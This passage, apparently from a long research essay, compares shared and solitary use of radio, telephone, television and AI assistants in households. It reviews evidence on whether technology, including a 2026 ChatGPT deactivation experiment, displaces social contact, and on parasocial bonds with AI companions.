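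Even in homes with only one television, people did not always watch together. DuMont began a regular daytime schedule on its New York station in November 1948, and CBS and NBC moved into daytime in earnest in 1951. The networks designed these programmes for housewives to watch while doing chores. British research that Spigel cites found that men and women used the same television differently, depending on how work and leisure were divided between them.

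The telephone was a shared device that people rarely used together, and families never regularly gathered around it as they did around the radio. On a party line, several households used one circuit, and neighbours could lift the receiver and listen. Private lines kept the neighbours out, but relatives still waited their turn, and whoever answered learned who was calling. The mobile phone removed the wait and the shared answering, because its number reaches a person instead of a house.

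### Does sharing follow from cost and size?

A simple argument from these histories is that people will use chatbots alone. Early machines were expensive and bulky, so each household shared one. As they became cheaper and smaller, people got their own and used them alone. A second chatbot account already costs a family little or nothing and takes up no space.

Cost and size explain well why families shared televisions, but they explain poorly why families shared radios. People listened to the simple crystal set alone, and the loudspeaker deliberately made listening a shared activity. Wall and Webber point out that wireless began as a military technology, valued for its mobility, and that broadcasting turned it into a piece of furniture.

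Prices and sizes fell, but small machines did not always find buyers. Invention & Technology's *Birth of the Boom Box* (1992) describes a short-lived craze for portable radios in the 1920s, more than two decades before the transistor. Schiffer's *The Portable Radio in American Life* (1991) dates personal portables to the 1940s. People could therefore buy a radio to carry away from the family long before most of them wanted one, or before it worked well enough to be worth carrying.

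Once a device is affordable, people still need a motive to use it alone. With television, one motive was that a set could show only one programme at a time and families disagreed about which to watch. Privacy was another. Wall and Webber argue that people wanted to listen privately before there were good machines for it, and they reject the idea that technology alone made listening solitary. The Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979, lacked the recording function and speaker of earlier portable tape machines, but people bought it because it let them listen privately.

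Cost still matters. Only the well-off could afford the electrophone, and personal listening reached a broader public only with radio. The wish for privacy seems old and widespread, but price determines how many people can act on it. A better version of the argument is that families share a technology when separate use costs too much, or when they want to do something together, such as follow a quiz or a football match.

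Smartphones began as personal devices, but in poorer households, particularly in low-income countries, several people often take turns using one phone, which suggests that cost affects whether people share a device. The software is still designed for a single owner, so anyone who borrows the phone may be able to read the owner's messages and, now, chatbot conversations.

### The smart speaker, a shared object with one owner

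Smart speakers are a harder test because families share them even though they are small and fairly cheap. Brause and Blank cite figures showing that the speakers had reached 24 percent of American households by 2018 and 20 percent of British ones by 2019.

The closest observation of people sharing a voice assistant at home comes from Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues, in *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018). They gave an Amazon Echo to five British households, three couples and two families of four, for a month. A separate recorder saved the minute before and the minute after anyone said "Alexa", capturing more than six hours of talk and 883 requests. The households could put the Echo wherever they liked, and all chose shared rooms, four a kitchen or dining area and one a living room. But the researchers had to set up each device on one member's Amazon account.

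The article analyses one family, under the pseudonym Kent, at dinner on Mother's Day, about a week after their Echo arrived. Susan, the mother, says she wants to play a game of guessing songs from their opening seconds. Her son Liam, about ten, objects. Carl, the father, reminds him what day it is, and Susan tells him to keep eating. Later, while Susan looks up the name of another quiz on her phone, her daughter Emma tells the Echo to resume music that the children know their parents dislike. Susan says "no hold on a minute", Emma repeats the command more loudly, and the music starts. Everyone can give the Echo orders, so the family decides whose turn it is through ordinary talk.

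They also cooperate to get the Echo working. When the game will not start, Carl, Emma and Susan take turns rewording the command. The others usually go quiet while someone is speaking to the Echo, or make a remark during the second or so of silence after "Alexa". After several failed requests for a "family quiz", the Echo offers to open "Neil Family Quiz", and Emma laughs. Much of the fun at this dinner came from the device's mistakes, which better speech recognition would remove. The recordings also cover only the first weeks of use, when the Echo was a novelty.

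After that, use is probably modest. The median household in Bentley and colleagues' study gave 4.1 commands a day. Mozilla reports a median of 10.0 a day from the logs of 88 Google Home users, but counts only days when they used the device. A minority of very busy days pulled the average up to 23.2. Neither study's figures show who was speaking or who else was in the room. *He Is Just Like Me* (2020) studied parents and children separately in 18 families, combining Google Home logs with interviews because people's accounts of their own behaviour over time can be inaccurate.

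Many households also have more than one smart speaker, as they came to have several radios and televisions. In Dashbot's *Exploring usage behavior of Alexa and Google Home voice assistants* (2019), a survey by a company in the voice-assistant business, about 58 percent of respondents had two or more devices. Nearly 60 percent had one in the living room, 51 percent in a bedroom and 42 percent in the kitchen. When television was about as new, sets were overwhelmingly in living rooms. Having more speakers doesn't necessarily mean using them alone, since some people buy several to hear the same podcast in every room, but a speaker in a bedroom has fewer people around it.

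### Chatbots begin with one person

People used chatbots alone on their own devices from the start, as they eventually came to use radio and television. Each adult could get a free account, so families never had to share one to save money.

Chatbot memory gives people a further reason to keep separate accounts. A television works equally well whoever watched it last, but a chatbot that stores what users tell it works less well on a shared account. It may answer a mother's question about her knee using details of her son's football injury. People who share an account can also read each other's questions. The more a company personalises its assistant, the more a family loses by sharing an account, even if a second one is free.

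This applies most strongly to AI companions. Feng and colleagues inspected open-source agents and found companions that recorded guesses about their users and the relationship. They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. Nine described their companion as a romantic partner, and three of them had relationships with several models or personas at once. The researchers had looked for people in sustained relationships with an AI, so the interviews cannot show what is typical. Still, one person with several AI companions is the reverse of a family sharing one television.

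Companies do offer ways to use a chatbot together. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced group chats, in which several people and ChatGPT write in one thread. At launch, ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in these chats or form new memories from them. This kept users' private conversations from coming up in front of friends, but it also made the assistant less personal than the one each member used alone.

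### Parents and children

Families with children have the clearest reasons to use AI together. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on language models in family education, lists studies in which parents and children read a story together and parents adapted questions the model had generated. In others, making creative work with AI brought families closer but also raised tensions over who was in control. *Learning Together* (2025), on AI support for parents' involvement in everyday learning, cites StoryBuddy, a system that lets parents choose how much to take part in a chatbot's storytelling.

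Researchers built or arranged much of this shared use, so it shows what families can do but is weak evidence of what they do unprompted. For *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025), researchers asked parents and children about their existing habits. A 15-year-old boy used AI to rewrite stories or homework to make them easier to understand. A 13-year-old girl had ChatGPT make surreal pictures, such as a cat riding a horse through space. A child can do both of these alone. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) cites research showing that parents are often unaware of their children's use, which would be unlikely if families mostly used chatbots together. Private use also makes it harder for a household to agree on rules.

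Some solitary use still leads to time together. *A Human-Centred AI System for Multi-Actor Planning and Collaboration in Family Learning* (2026) describes a homework system in which the chatbot addresses the parent at one stage. It checks the child's answers, writes one or two similar practice problems for each question, and advises the parent on how to explain them in simple language. The parent then teaches the child. One father in the study was a security officer with a high-school education and a son in fifth grade. A parent in his position might otherwise have left the homework to a tutor or teacher. If a survey asked him whether he used AI alone, he would say yes, even though it led him to spend the evening with his son.

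### One agent, several people

To serve everyone in a household, an agent would first have to identify who was speaking. Ye, Zhang and colleagues write in *Homebot* (2026) that most home assistants "implicitly assume one primary user". Their program, which runs on a language model and takes requests by voice or through messaging apps, can try to do this. It turns a short stretch of speech into numbers that represent the voice and compares them with samples that family members recorded earlier. If the closest match is good enough, it attaches that person's name to the request. Otherwise it labels the speaker a guest.

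Homebot saves each personal or group messaging chat until somebody clears it. It deletes each voice conversation when the exchange ends, so the spoken interface that everybody shares has no lasting memory. Ye and colleagues plan to add long-term memory for each household member and for the home, but they have not built it, and they report no trial with families.

An assistant that recognises each person in a home still has to decide what to do when they disagree. Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, give the example of a child who likes bright lights and a neurodivergent relative, such as someone with autism, who needs dim ones. If each has a separate agent, the agents may send the lamps contradictory commands. Chandra and Navneet propose a single agent that keeps everyone's needs in one memory and looks for a fair compromise. Users set how much it may decide by itself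 with a slider. The design was refined in a two-hour online workshop with 12 people. The test results can't show whether it works, because the abstract gives a fairness score of 90 percent against 85 for a system of several agents, while the introduction gives 82 against 61.

Lighting is also an easy case, since a lamp can be half bright or the relatives can take turns. Conflicts over information are harder. Chandra and Navneet's design includes daily reports to parents on their children's activities. In the household-safety study, parents imagined an agent that would oversee their children online, while children were open to one that would work with them like a friend. An agent can't keep what a teenager tells it private and also report it to the parents. Parents in the 2026 study of moderation wanted chatbots to reflect both their own wishes and their children's needs, which may conflict.

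Susan and Emma clashed over the music because both were giving orders to the same device. If each had used a private assistant, they would not have quarreled at the table or had to work out whose turn it was. Separate accounts also spare designers from deciding which relative the device should obey, which gives companies another reason to prefer them. But the conflict may return in another form, for instance when two partners each consult their own assistant about an argument.

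### A forecast, and what would refute it

Most conversation with AI at home will probably remain solitary through 2030, with one person asking and then reading or hearing the answer on a personal account. Conversation with AI companions is even more likely to be solitary. People will still use AI together briefly, through speakers for music, timers, quizzes and quick questions at dinner, and when parents help younger children with reading or homework. Many people will use AI separately in the same room, each on a phone, much like the family with headphones in the garden in 1925.

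The history of radio is the best reason to doubt that people will mostly use AI alone. Headphones could have made radio seem like a solitary medium in 1923, but loudspeakers soon let people listen together. Home speakers that run on language models may likewise let people use chatbots together. A speaker that follows a conversation among four people, and doesn't mistake a family quiz for "Neil Family Quiz", would be far more useful at dinner than the one the Kents had.

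Radio gave every listener the same programme, so a family lost nothing by listening together. A chatbot's answer depends on who asks and on what that person has said before, and when a group shares one, the others have to wait while one person talks. The telephone is similar. Speakerphones let a whole family join a call, and families use them to greet a grandparent, but most calls are still between two people. Smart speakers with language models will probably lead people to use AI together more often, though still less often than alone.

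The forecast would be wrong if families with such speakers began asking most of their questions in the kitchen instead of through private accounts, or if joint accounts with a common memory became as ordinary as shared television subscriptions. It would also count against the forecast if parents and children usually used chatbots together beyond the early school years. The large surveys described earlier measure individuals' own use, so they would miss much of this. A better test would be a diary study that recorded, for each use of AI, whose account it was, who else was in the room and whether they joined in.

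## Does use replace contact with other people?

If people mostly use AI assistants alone, that use may replace time with others. It may also replace television, or an assistant may save its user enough time on chores to go out with friends. People also asked whether the telephone, television and the internet would replace contact with others, and researchers have since answered the question for each, with varying confidence.

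### Displacement and its rivals

Displacement happens when using a technology replaces time or dealings with other people. In the familiar kind, the technology takes up the hours itself, so someone who watches television all evening cannot also go to choir practice. A technology can also remove a reason for contact while taking hardly any time. Asking a chatbot how long to roast a chicken takes a minute, but someone who would otherwise have phoned their mother misses that conversation.

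A technology may instead increase contact in two ways. It may speed up work and chores, and people may spend some of the time saved with others. It may also add contact directly, by making people easier to reach or giving them something to do together, as the homework system described earlier did for a father and son.

These claims describe the average person, and an average can hide opposite effects on different people. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) sets out two hypotheses about who benefits. Under the rich-get-richer hypothesis, a technology most helps people who already have many social ties. Outgoing people use it to talk to more people, and people with supportive families use it to keep in closer touch. Under the social compensation hypothesis, it most helps people with few ties, who use it to find company and advice they lack locally. People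 with good relationships may even be worse off if they neglect close friends for weaker ties online. The paper compares this risk to a finding that support groups can harm cancer patients whose spouses already give them plenty of emotional support.

### The telephone

In 1926 the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's society, discussed whether the telephone was breaking up home life and "the old practice of visiting friends". Others worried about too much contact. Smithsonian magazine quotes an American professor who complained in 1929 that telephones and cars let neighbours turn a person's leisure into "a series of interruptions".

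By the middle of the twentieth century, researchers had found no sign that the telephone had reduced social contact, and some had found that people with telephones wrote more letters than people without. Fischer reached a similar conclusion about the three Californian communities he studied. Women there used the telephone to organise church activities and their children's friendships, and it relieved the loneliness and boredom of rural life.

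This evidence counts against the fear that calls would replace visits and letters. It is weaker evidence that the telephone caused people to have more contact. Families that could pay the monthly charge probably also had more schooling than others, and more relatives living far away to write to. The same doubt applies to a more recent Pew finding that teenagers who text the most also spend the most time with friends face to face, because popular teenagers probably do a lot of both.

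People who do a lot of one activity often do more of others too. The political scientist Robert Putnam pointed out in 1995 that people who listen to a lot of classical music are more likely than others to go to a Chicago Cubs baseball game. He thought television was the main exception.

### Television in a Canadian valley and 600 Javanese villages

Putnam tried to explain why Americans were joining fewer clubs and trusting one another less. He traced the decline to people born after about 1930, and observed that the generation before them was the last to grow up without television. Among people with similar schooling, those who read newspapers more than average and watched television less than average belonged to 76 percent more civic organisations than those who did the reverse. From such differences he estimated that the growth of viewing over four decades might directly account for a quarter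 to a half of the decline in trust and membership. He acknowledged, though, that the cause is unclear, since people may watch more television because they have few friends to go out with.

A small town in British Columbia offered a way round this problem. *The Town Without Television, Part 1*, McMillen's comic about the research, tells how Tannis MacBeth, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, learned in 1973 that a town of 658 people was about to get television, 21 years after Canadian broadcasts began. Mountains around its deep valley had blocked the signal. The town had radio, telephones, a newspaper and a cinema. Its residents had petitioned for television, and some already owned sets that showed only static. Their interest matters because a town that had refused television on principle might have been unusually sociable to begin with.

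MacBeth's team called the town Notel. They surveyed how residents spent their time and gave them tests and questionnaires in 1973 and again in 1975. They also studied two comparison towns that already had television. According to Putnam's summary, people of all ages took less part in social, recreational and community activities after television arrived. The design is good, but the evidence for change comes from one very small town.

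Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, ran a much larger test. Social capital means the groups and ties that link people together. He collected data in 2003 and 2004 from more than 600 villages in East and Central Java, where mountains left some villages with fewer television channels than others nearby. Before private television began, villages with good and bad reception were alike in most of the ways he could check.

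These villages had an average of 179 groups each, including religious study circles, neighbourhood associations and savings clubs, and the average adult went to about 11 meetings in three months. For each extra television channel a village could receive, its people watched about seven more minutes of television a day. They also listened to about seven more minutes of radio, probably because places with good television reception also had good radio reception, so Olken treated the 14 minutes as a single effect. With each extra channel, a village had about 7 percent fewer groups, and a typical adult took part in about 4 percent fewer types of activity. The decline was steepest in self-help projects, neighbourhood associations, school committees and savings clubs. People had not moved to informal gatherings instead, and they said they trusted others less.

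Fourteen minutes a day is more than an hour and a half a week, perhaps as long as one village meeting, so lost time could explain part of the drop in attendance. It explains the fall in trust less easily, which Olken takes as a sign that something besides lost time was involved.

Olken also checked the result by comparing surveys from before and after private television spread in Indonesia. Until 1993, Indonesians outside the capital had a single state channel, and private stations then spread unevenly across the country. He found that each new channel in a subdistrict cut the chance that a person took part in any social organisation over three months by 2.4 percentage points.

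The villages did not seem to be worse run as a result. Each was building a road with public money and had to plan it and account for the spending at open meetings. Where reception was better, fewer people came, but just as many spoke, and the meetings were no less likely to discuss corruption or to vote for serious action against it. Engineers estimated what each road had really cost, and the gap between that figure and the official cost was no larger in villages with more television. Apparently the people who stayed at home had not been the ones preventing corruption, so people can lose contact with each other and still keep some of the benefits they valued it for.

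Television hurt some activities far more than others. In Britain, variety theatre and cinema collapsed, while dance halls and spectator sports continued to flourish. Television was a fair substitute for watching a comedian on stage, but not for dancing with someone.

Some of the early losses also recovered. Broadcasting Telecasting (1957), an American trade magazine, reported on an annual survey in which cinema attendance had dropped 77 percent among early television buyers. By 1957 that trend had turned, people had returned to some of their activities outside the home, and weekly viewing hours had fallen for the first time in the survey's history. But the recovery in outside activity was small for any one evening, and viewing later rose again. Putnam notes that by 1995 households with television watched over 50 percent more than in the 1950s. In Java, too, Olken found the effect about ten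 years after private channels began.

### Television and voting

Voting has the best records of any community activity, although it is not contact with other people. Turnout figures exist for almost every county, while detailed data on Americans' participation in groups during the 1950s are scarce.

Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, compared similar American counties that got television at different times. The Second World War and then the freeze on new licences had delayed television in many cities, and each station also reached small rural counties around its city. He estimated that television reduced turnout in congressional elections held between presidential ones by 2 percent per decade after its arrival, which accounts for about half of the decline in turnout in those elections since the 1950s. For presidential years the estimate was about a quarter of the decline,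 but it was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

Gentzkow's explanation is that television displaced newspapers and radio, which had carried more political news, especially about local races. When television reached an area, people read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio. In a 1952 national survey, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates for Congress. But another economist had found that radio raised turnout in elections for governor in the 1930s. Gentzkow suggests that people did not have to give up newspapers for radio because they could read and listen at the same time.

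In Norway, by contrast, state television modestly raised voter turnout. Sorensen (2016), in *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout*, compared the spread of the signal in the 1960s and 1970s, which depended mostly on geography, with four decades of turnout in each municipality. Television quickly became a major source of political information and aroused interest in politics. Commercial cable television spread after Norway opened broadcasting to competition in 1981, and Ellingsen and Hernæs (2018), in *The impact of commercial television on turnout and public policy*, found that it significantly reduced turnout in local elections. Where people had cable, they also came across less political information in the media.

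Public television is not always better for voting than commercial television, as Canada in the 1950s shows. Until 1958, a Canadian district could have a public station or a private one, but not both. *From Couch to Poll* (Bühler and Dickens, 2024) found that turnout fell only in districts with public stations. Newspaper circulation dropped at a similar rate in both kinds of district, and the stations showed similar amounts of entertainment. But the private stations carried more than twice as much local information, because it was cheap to make, while the public ones concentrated on national news. Viewers of private stations therefore got local news on television in place of their local newspaper.

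Television can raise or lower participation, depending on what people watch and what they give up to watch it. Similarly, the effects measured for today's AI assistants may not apply to assistants designed differently. An assistant that suggested asking a friend who knows about boilers, for example, might have a different effect from one that simply answered the question.

### The internet: a harm that faded

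In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut, Sara Kiesler and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave computers and internet access to 93 families in Pittsburgh for a project called HomeNet. They recruited the families through high-school journalism programmes and community organisations. Their server recorded how long each person spent online, how much email they sent and received, and which websites they visited. Participants also answered surveys before they went online and again in 1997.

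*Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Heavier users talked less with their families and ended up with smaller social circles, both locally and further away. They also became lonelier and more stressed, and had more symptoms of depression. The effects were small. Kraut and colleagues called them a paradox because people used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually does people good.

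The researchers surveyed the participants again in February 1998, two to three years after they had first gone online. In *Internet Paradox Revisited*, Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2002) analysed 208 of them and found that the harms had largely disappeared, except for the increase in stress. Heavier use was associated with more depressive symptoms in the first period and fewer in the second. It was also associated with greater loneliness in the first period, but not in the second.

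A new study in 1998 and 1999 followed people in the Pittsburgh area who had recently bought a computer or a television. Kiesler and colleagues planned it as a randomised experiment, and report 446 participants. They offered free internet service to half of the households that had bought computers, and money to the other half. But within six months 84 percent of the households offered money had got internet access on their own, compared with 94 percent of those offered it free, so the researchers had to merge the groups and compare heavier with lighter users, as before.

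This time, heavier users' social circles grew, they spent more time face to face with friends and family, and they trusted people more, although they also felt more stressed and knew less about Pittsburgh. As participants came online, television was the only home activity whose hours declined overall. The internet seems to have displaced television, which had itself displaced time with other people.

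The gains went mostly to people who were already sociable, a pattern known as "the rich get richer." Extraverts who used the internet a lot became less lonely and more involved in their communities, and their self-esteem rose. Among introverts, heavy use was associated with greater loneliness. Later research on social networking sites has also found support for social compensation, in which less sociable people benefit, so the HomeNet result may not hold for every service or every kind of shyness.

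Kiesler and colleagues suggest that the harm faded because the internet had changed. Between 1995 and 1998, the number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled. A family that went online in 1995 had few friends and relatives online to write to, but by 1998 it had many more. New services such as instant messaging had also made it easier to talk to people one already knew. But the participants also gained experience over those years, and the researchers could not separate the two causes.

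Kraut publicly took back his early warning. In Boston Review, Fischer recalls that the New York Times headline was "Cyberspace Isn't So Lonely After All". He concludes from later studies that electronic communication does not generally replace meeting in person. The 1998 result was never strong evidence of harm, because every family in the study had the internet, so researchers could only compare heavier users with lighter ones.

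### From smartphones to assistants

Once smartphones had spread, hardly anyone was left to form a comparison group without them, so researchers began asking people to give up mobile internet or social media. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues blocked mobile internet on participants' phones and reported in 2025 that the participants' attention, mental health and well-being improved. Experiments in which people gave up social media, including two that Gentzkow worked on, bear more directly on whether use replaces contact with other people. Zhao and colleagues cite them as evidence that people who abstain can become happier and more socially active offline.

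This and the HomeNet follow-up can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. In 1998 people used the internet largely to email friends and relatives, while a smartphone in 2025 also offers endless entertainment. An hour of watching video and an hour of messaging a sister both count as "internet use", but they probably have very different effects on how much someone sees other people.

### Two weeks without AI

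Zhao and colleagues, including Kraut, ran their deactivation experiment between May and July 2026 and published it that November. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on a website that recruits people for paid studies, invited 1,250 who qualified, and ended up with the 625 participants described earlier. They assigned about half to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day.

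The participants mostly did not use AI for company. Some 84 percent said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Any effect on their social lives would therefore be a by-product of ordinary use, unlike in trials that give people a chatbot for company.

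Participants filled in five surveys. On other days they reported how many people they had dealt with and how long they had socialised and worked. The table shows the main differences between the 14-day and one-day groups, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of going without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
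| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 |
| Social interactions per day (daily reports) | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising (daily reports) | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working (daily reports) | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | 0.02 |

The participants who gave up AI became less lonely and saw more people, and the gap in daily interactions widened over the two weeks. They also spent more time socialising, and that gap grew from day to day too, but this increase could more easily be chance. They did not spend noticeably more or less time working, which is surprising if AI saves people hours of work. Perhaps they got less done in the same hours, or AI had been improving their work instead of shortening it.

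Their mood and general psychological well-being did not change. Two weeks may have been too short, or the extra contact too slight, to make people happier.

Two weeks after the experiment, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had abstained for 14 days were still less lonely than the others. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which they had not at the end of the 14 days. They said they were using AI less, but the ChatGPT records of the 326 who shared them show a smaller drop, not clearly different from the drop in the control group.

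This pattern is puzzling because, if using AI made people lonely, one would expect the benefit to shrink when they went back to it. Two weeks without ChatGPT may have been long enough to restart a habit, such as having lunch with a colleague, that continued after ChatGPT came back. The figure may also be unreliable, because it is based on the roughly seven in ten participants who replied.

### Did people turn to each other for help?

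Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants replace help that people used to ask each other for. Deciding what to buy or how to word an email isn't a social activity, but it gives people a reason to talk, and even brief exchanges can make them feel that they belong. An assistant is always available and never makes people feel that they are imposing, so they stop asking each other.

Some participants said that when they could not use ChatGPT, they asked relatives for recipes and worked through ideas with colleagues instead. The researchers asked the abstainers how their social lives had changed and used a language model to sort the answers by theme. Only 7.7 percent of answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, while 18.8 percent mentioned seeking more contact generally. Another theme, more free time or fewer distractions, appeared in 9.2 percent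 of answers and fits the older pattern of technology taking up hours that people could spend together. Overall, 41.5 percent described better social interactions, 42.3 percent little or no change, and 8.8 percent worse or mixed ones.

People do not always know why their behaviour changed, and someone who asked a colleague two extra questions a week may not have thought it worth writing down. Still, these answers fit several small causes better than one large one.

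The researchers also used mediation analysis to check whether the people whose social lives had changed most after one week were less lonely at the end. The link through time spent socialising was 0.025 standard deviations, and the link through satisfaction with social contact was 0.054. Both are modest, and the confidence interval for the first only just excludes zero. The researchers assigned AI use at random but could not do the same for satisfaction, so people who were becoming less lonely for some other reason might also have begun to enjoy company more.

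Another result suggests that assistants replace occasions for contact rather than hours of it. Stopping ChatGPT reduced loneliness more among people who had had an account for longer, but the effect did not depend on how long they had used it each day. If assistants filled the evening as television does, one would expect the heaviest daily users to benefit most from stopping. Someone who has had an assistant for three years may have lost the habit of asking other people, even if they use it for only twenty minutes a day.

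### How much weight the result can bear

The estimated effect on loneliness is small and imprecise. An estimate of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.03 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19, or from almost nothing to modest. Zhao and colleagues sized the study to detect an effect of at least 0.3. When a study is too small to reliably detect an effect, statistically significant estimates of that effect tend to be too large.

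The researchers had also announced in advance that they would compare loneliness at the start and the end, but they then used a method that included all the surveys in between. They report that the planned type of comparison gave estimates of similar size and in the same direction. The results for in-person contact and social support are somewhat firmer, since both held up after a correction for testing several outcomes at once.

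Many people dropped out, more of them from the control group. Among those assigned to give up AI for 14 days, 86 percent completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the control group, who were assigned to give it up for one day. Money probably explains the difference, because the 14-day group could earn an 80-dollar bonus for complying and the control group only 5.71 dollars. If the people who left the control group were busy and had full social lives, those who stayed would be lonelier than the original group, and giving up AI would seem more beneficial than it was. The researchers got similar results when they gave extra weight to participants who resembled the dropouts, but this corrects only for differences they had measured.

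Participants also knew whether they were giving up AI for a day or for two weeks, and they reported their own loneliness. Someone earning $80 for two weeks without AI may feel that it ought to have helped, and so report being less lonely. But their mood did not improve, and someone who wanted to please the researchers or was simply glad of the money would probably have reported a better mood too.

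About 19 percent of the abstainers who finished the study broke the rules at some point. The software blocked assistants in the Chrome browser and could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but the study relied on participants to be honest about using other assistants on their phones. Undetected use would make the effect of giving up AI completely look smaller than it is.

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that regular users see slightly more of other people when they stop using AI, and weaker evidence that they feel less lonely. It is a better study than the 1998 HomeNet study because the people who stopped were chosen at random.

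### Will this effect fade too?

Kraut's earlier HomeNet study also found a small increase in loneliness among people who had taken up a new technology for harmless purposes, but the increase was gone within about two years. Repeating the AI experiment in 2028 could show whether the increase it found fades too.

Kiesler and colleagues' explanation for the recovery does not apply to AI assistants. The internet became more sociable as more people joined because each new user was someone else to write to. A friend who gets a ChatGPT account is no easier to reach, and may even be less likely to call with a question. The participants who gave up AI for two weeks could ask people who still had it, and some of those people may well have looked up the answer on ChatGPT.

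The results by account age suggest the same thing. In HomeNet the harm appeared in the first year or so online and then disappeared, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the largest effect among people who had used ChatGPT longest. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people who chose to sign up in 2022 or 2023 may differ from later users in many ways. But it is the opposite of what we would expect if people learned with practice to fit an assistant around their friends.

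An assistant is more like television than email in that a person can spend an hour with it without dealing with anyone else. Television's effects on community life eased in the 1950s but were still there decades later. But the comparison exaggerates the likely harm, because television took up hours of people's evenings and most people use assistants for much less time.

Assistants could also change, as the internet did. Zhao and colleagues recommend designing them to encourage contact between people, and group chats are a small step in that direction. Personal agents might add or remove a lot of contact. An agent could arrange a dinner with four busy friends, or it could settle a question with a friend's agent so that neither friend has to call. Companies will decide much of this, and they get more business from a user who asks the assistant than from one who asks a neighbour.

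AI assistants will most likely cause a small, lasting reduction in everyday contact with other people, mostly in the minor requests that people once made of relatives and colleagues. If the HomeNet pattern holds, sociable people will hardly notice, because they have plenty of other reasons to see their friends. Those whose contacts were mainly practical will probably lose more, such as a man who lives alone and used to ask the woman at the hardware shop how to fix things. Zhao and colleagues compared people by their use of AI, not by how sociable they were, so this difference remains a guess.

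A better experiment would randomly assign whole groups, such as offices, student houses or families, to go without AI assistants. If people stop asking one another because everyone has an assistant, members of a group that gives them up together should gain more contact than someone who gives them up alone. If they gain no more, or if longer trials find that the gain disappears after a few months, the result would resemble HomeNet's, where the early decline in social contact linked to internet use later faded.

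## Can a machine be company?

Giving up AI for two weeks made participants in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues slightly less lonely, though few had used it for company. Other people do use chatbots this way. If it makes them feel less alone for an hour, that has some value, but they may still have nobody to drive them home from hospital. Researchers therefore need to know how long the relief lasts and how the rest of a person's social life changes in the meantime.

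A milder version of this question arose in the 1950s, when millions of people felt they knew the hosts of their favourite radio and television programmes.

### Friends on the radio

In 1956, the American social scientists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl named this feeling a para-social relationship, now usually written "parasocial". The term means a one-sided bond with a media figure who does not know the person who feels it. Their main examples were announcers, quizmasters and interviewers, who appeared as themselves. Such a host looked into the camera, chatted as if to one viewer, and came back at the same hour every day or week. After some months, regular viewers knew the host's jokes and moods much as they knew a colleague's.

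Some programmes mainly offered company. On *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio show of around 1950, a woman with a low voice played records and talked to one unnamed man as if he had just come home to her. Listeners wrote her letters, but she could not respond to what a man said to his radio. Horton and Wohl thought this lack of reciprocity separated the parasocial bond from friendship. They considered such bonds harmless for most people, who also had ordinary friends, but worried about people who had them instead of friends.

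Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people treat machines socially even when there is no human performer. In one of their experiments, people who had worked with a computer rated it more kindly when they typed their ratings into that computer than when they used a different one, as if to spare its feelings. It takes little to set off this behaviour. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano asked people to play Wordle and similar word games every day, and some players attributed traces of a mind to the games.

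### What changes when the figure answers

A radio host could ask "How are you tonight?" but had to carry on regardless of the answer. An AI companion replies to the answer, and if it stores what users tell it, it can ask the next day how the job interview went. Users can also shape its character, as the woman on Douban did when she made her AI boyfriend shy. They steer much of the conversation, which Horton and Wohl's viewers could not do.

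So far, a machine's ability to reply seems to matter more to people than its memory of them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People rated the memory of chatbots that had access to their earlier conversations at 84 out of 100, and the memory of those that did not at 33. Yet this access hardly changed how much they liked the chatbot, and it moved their view of it from "tool" towards "friend" by only about three points. People also thought that chatbots with a warm manner were more personalised, even when those chatbots had no record of them. However, four weeks may be too short to show the effect of a year of shared history.

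In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School lists seven features that strengthen people's emotional bonds, including the ability to respond, constant availability, apparent empathy and a lack of judgement. Celebrities have only one of the seven, an inner life. Pets respond and don't judge, but they cannot discuss a bad day at work. Human friends can, but they are sometimes unavailable or irritable. AI companions have at least a measure of all seven, if one counts an inner life that users merely perceive. This is one researcher's classification and not a measurement, but survey results he cites are consistent with it. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anybody except a close family member, while ChatGPT users put their assistant below every human relationship.

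The word "parasocial" now only partly fits bonds with AI. Kirk and colleagues still use it, while De Freitas prefers "attachment", the term psychologists first used for an infant's bond with its carers. AI companions can respond and have information about their users, so that part of the old definition no longer holds. But the bond still runs one way because, as far as anyone can tell, a companion has no life that its user could make better or worse.

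### Giving something back

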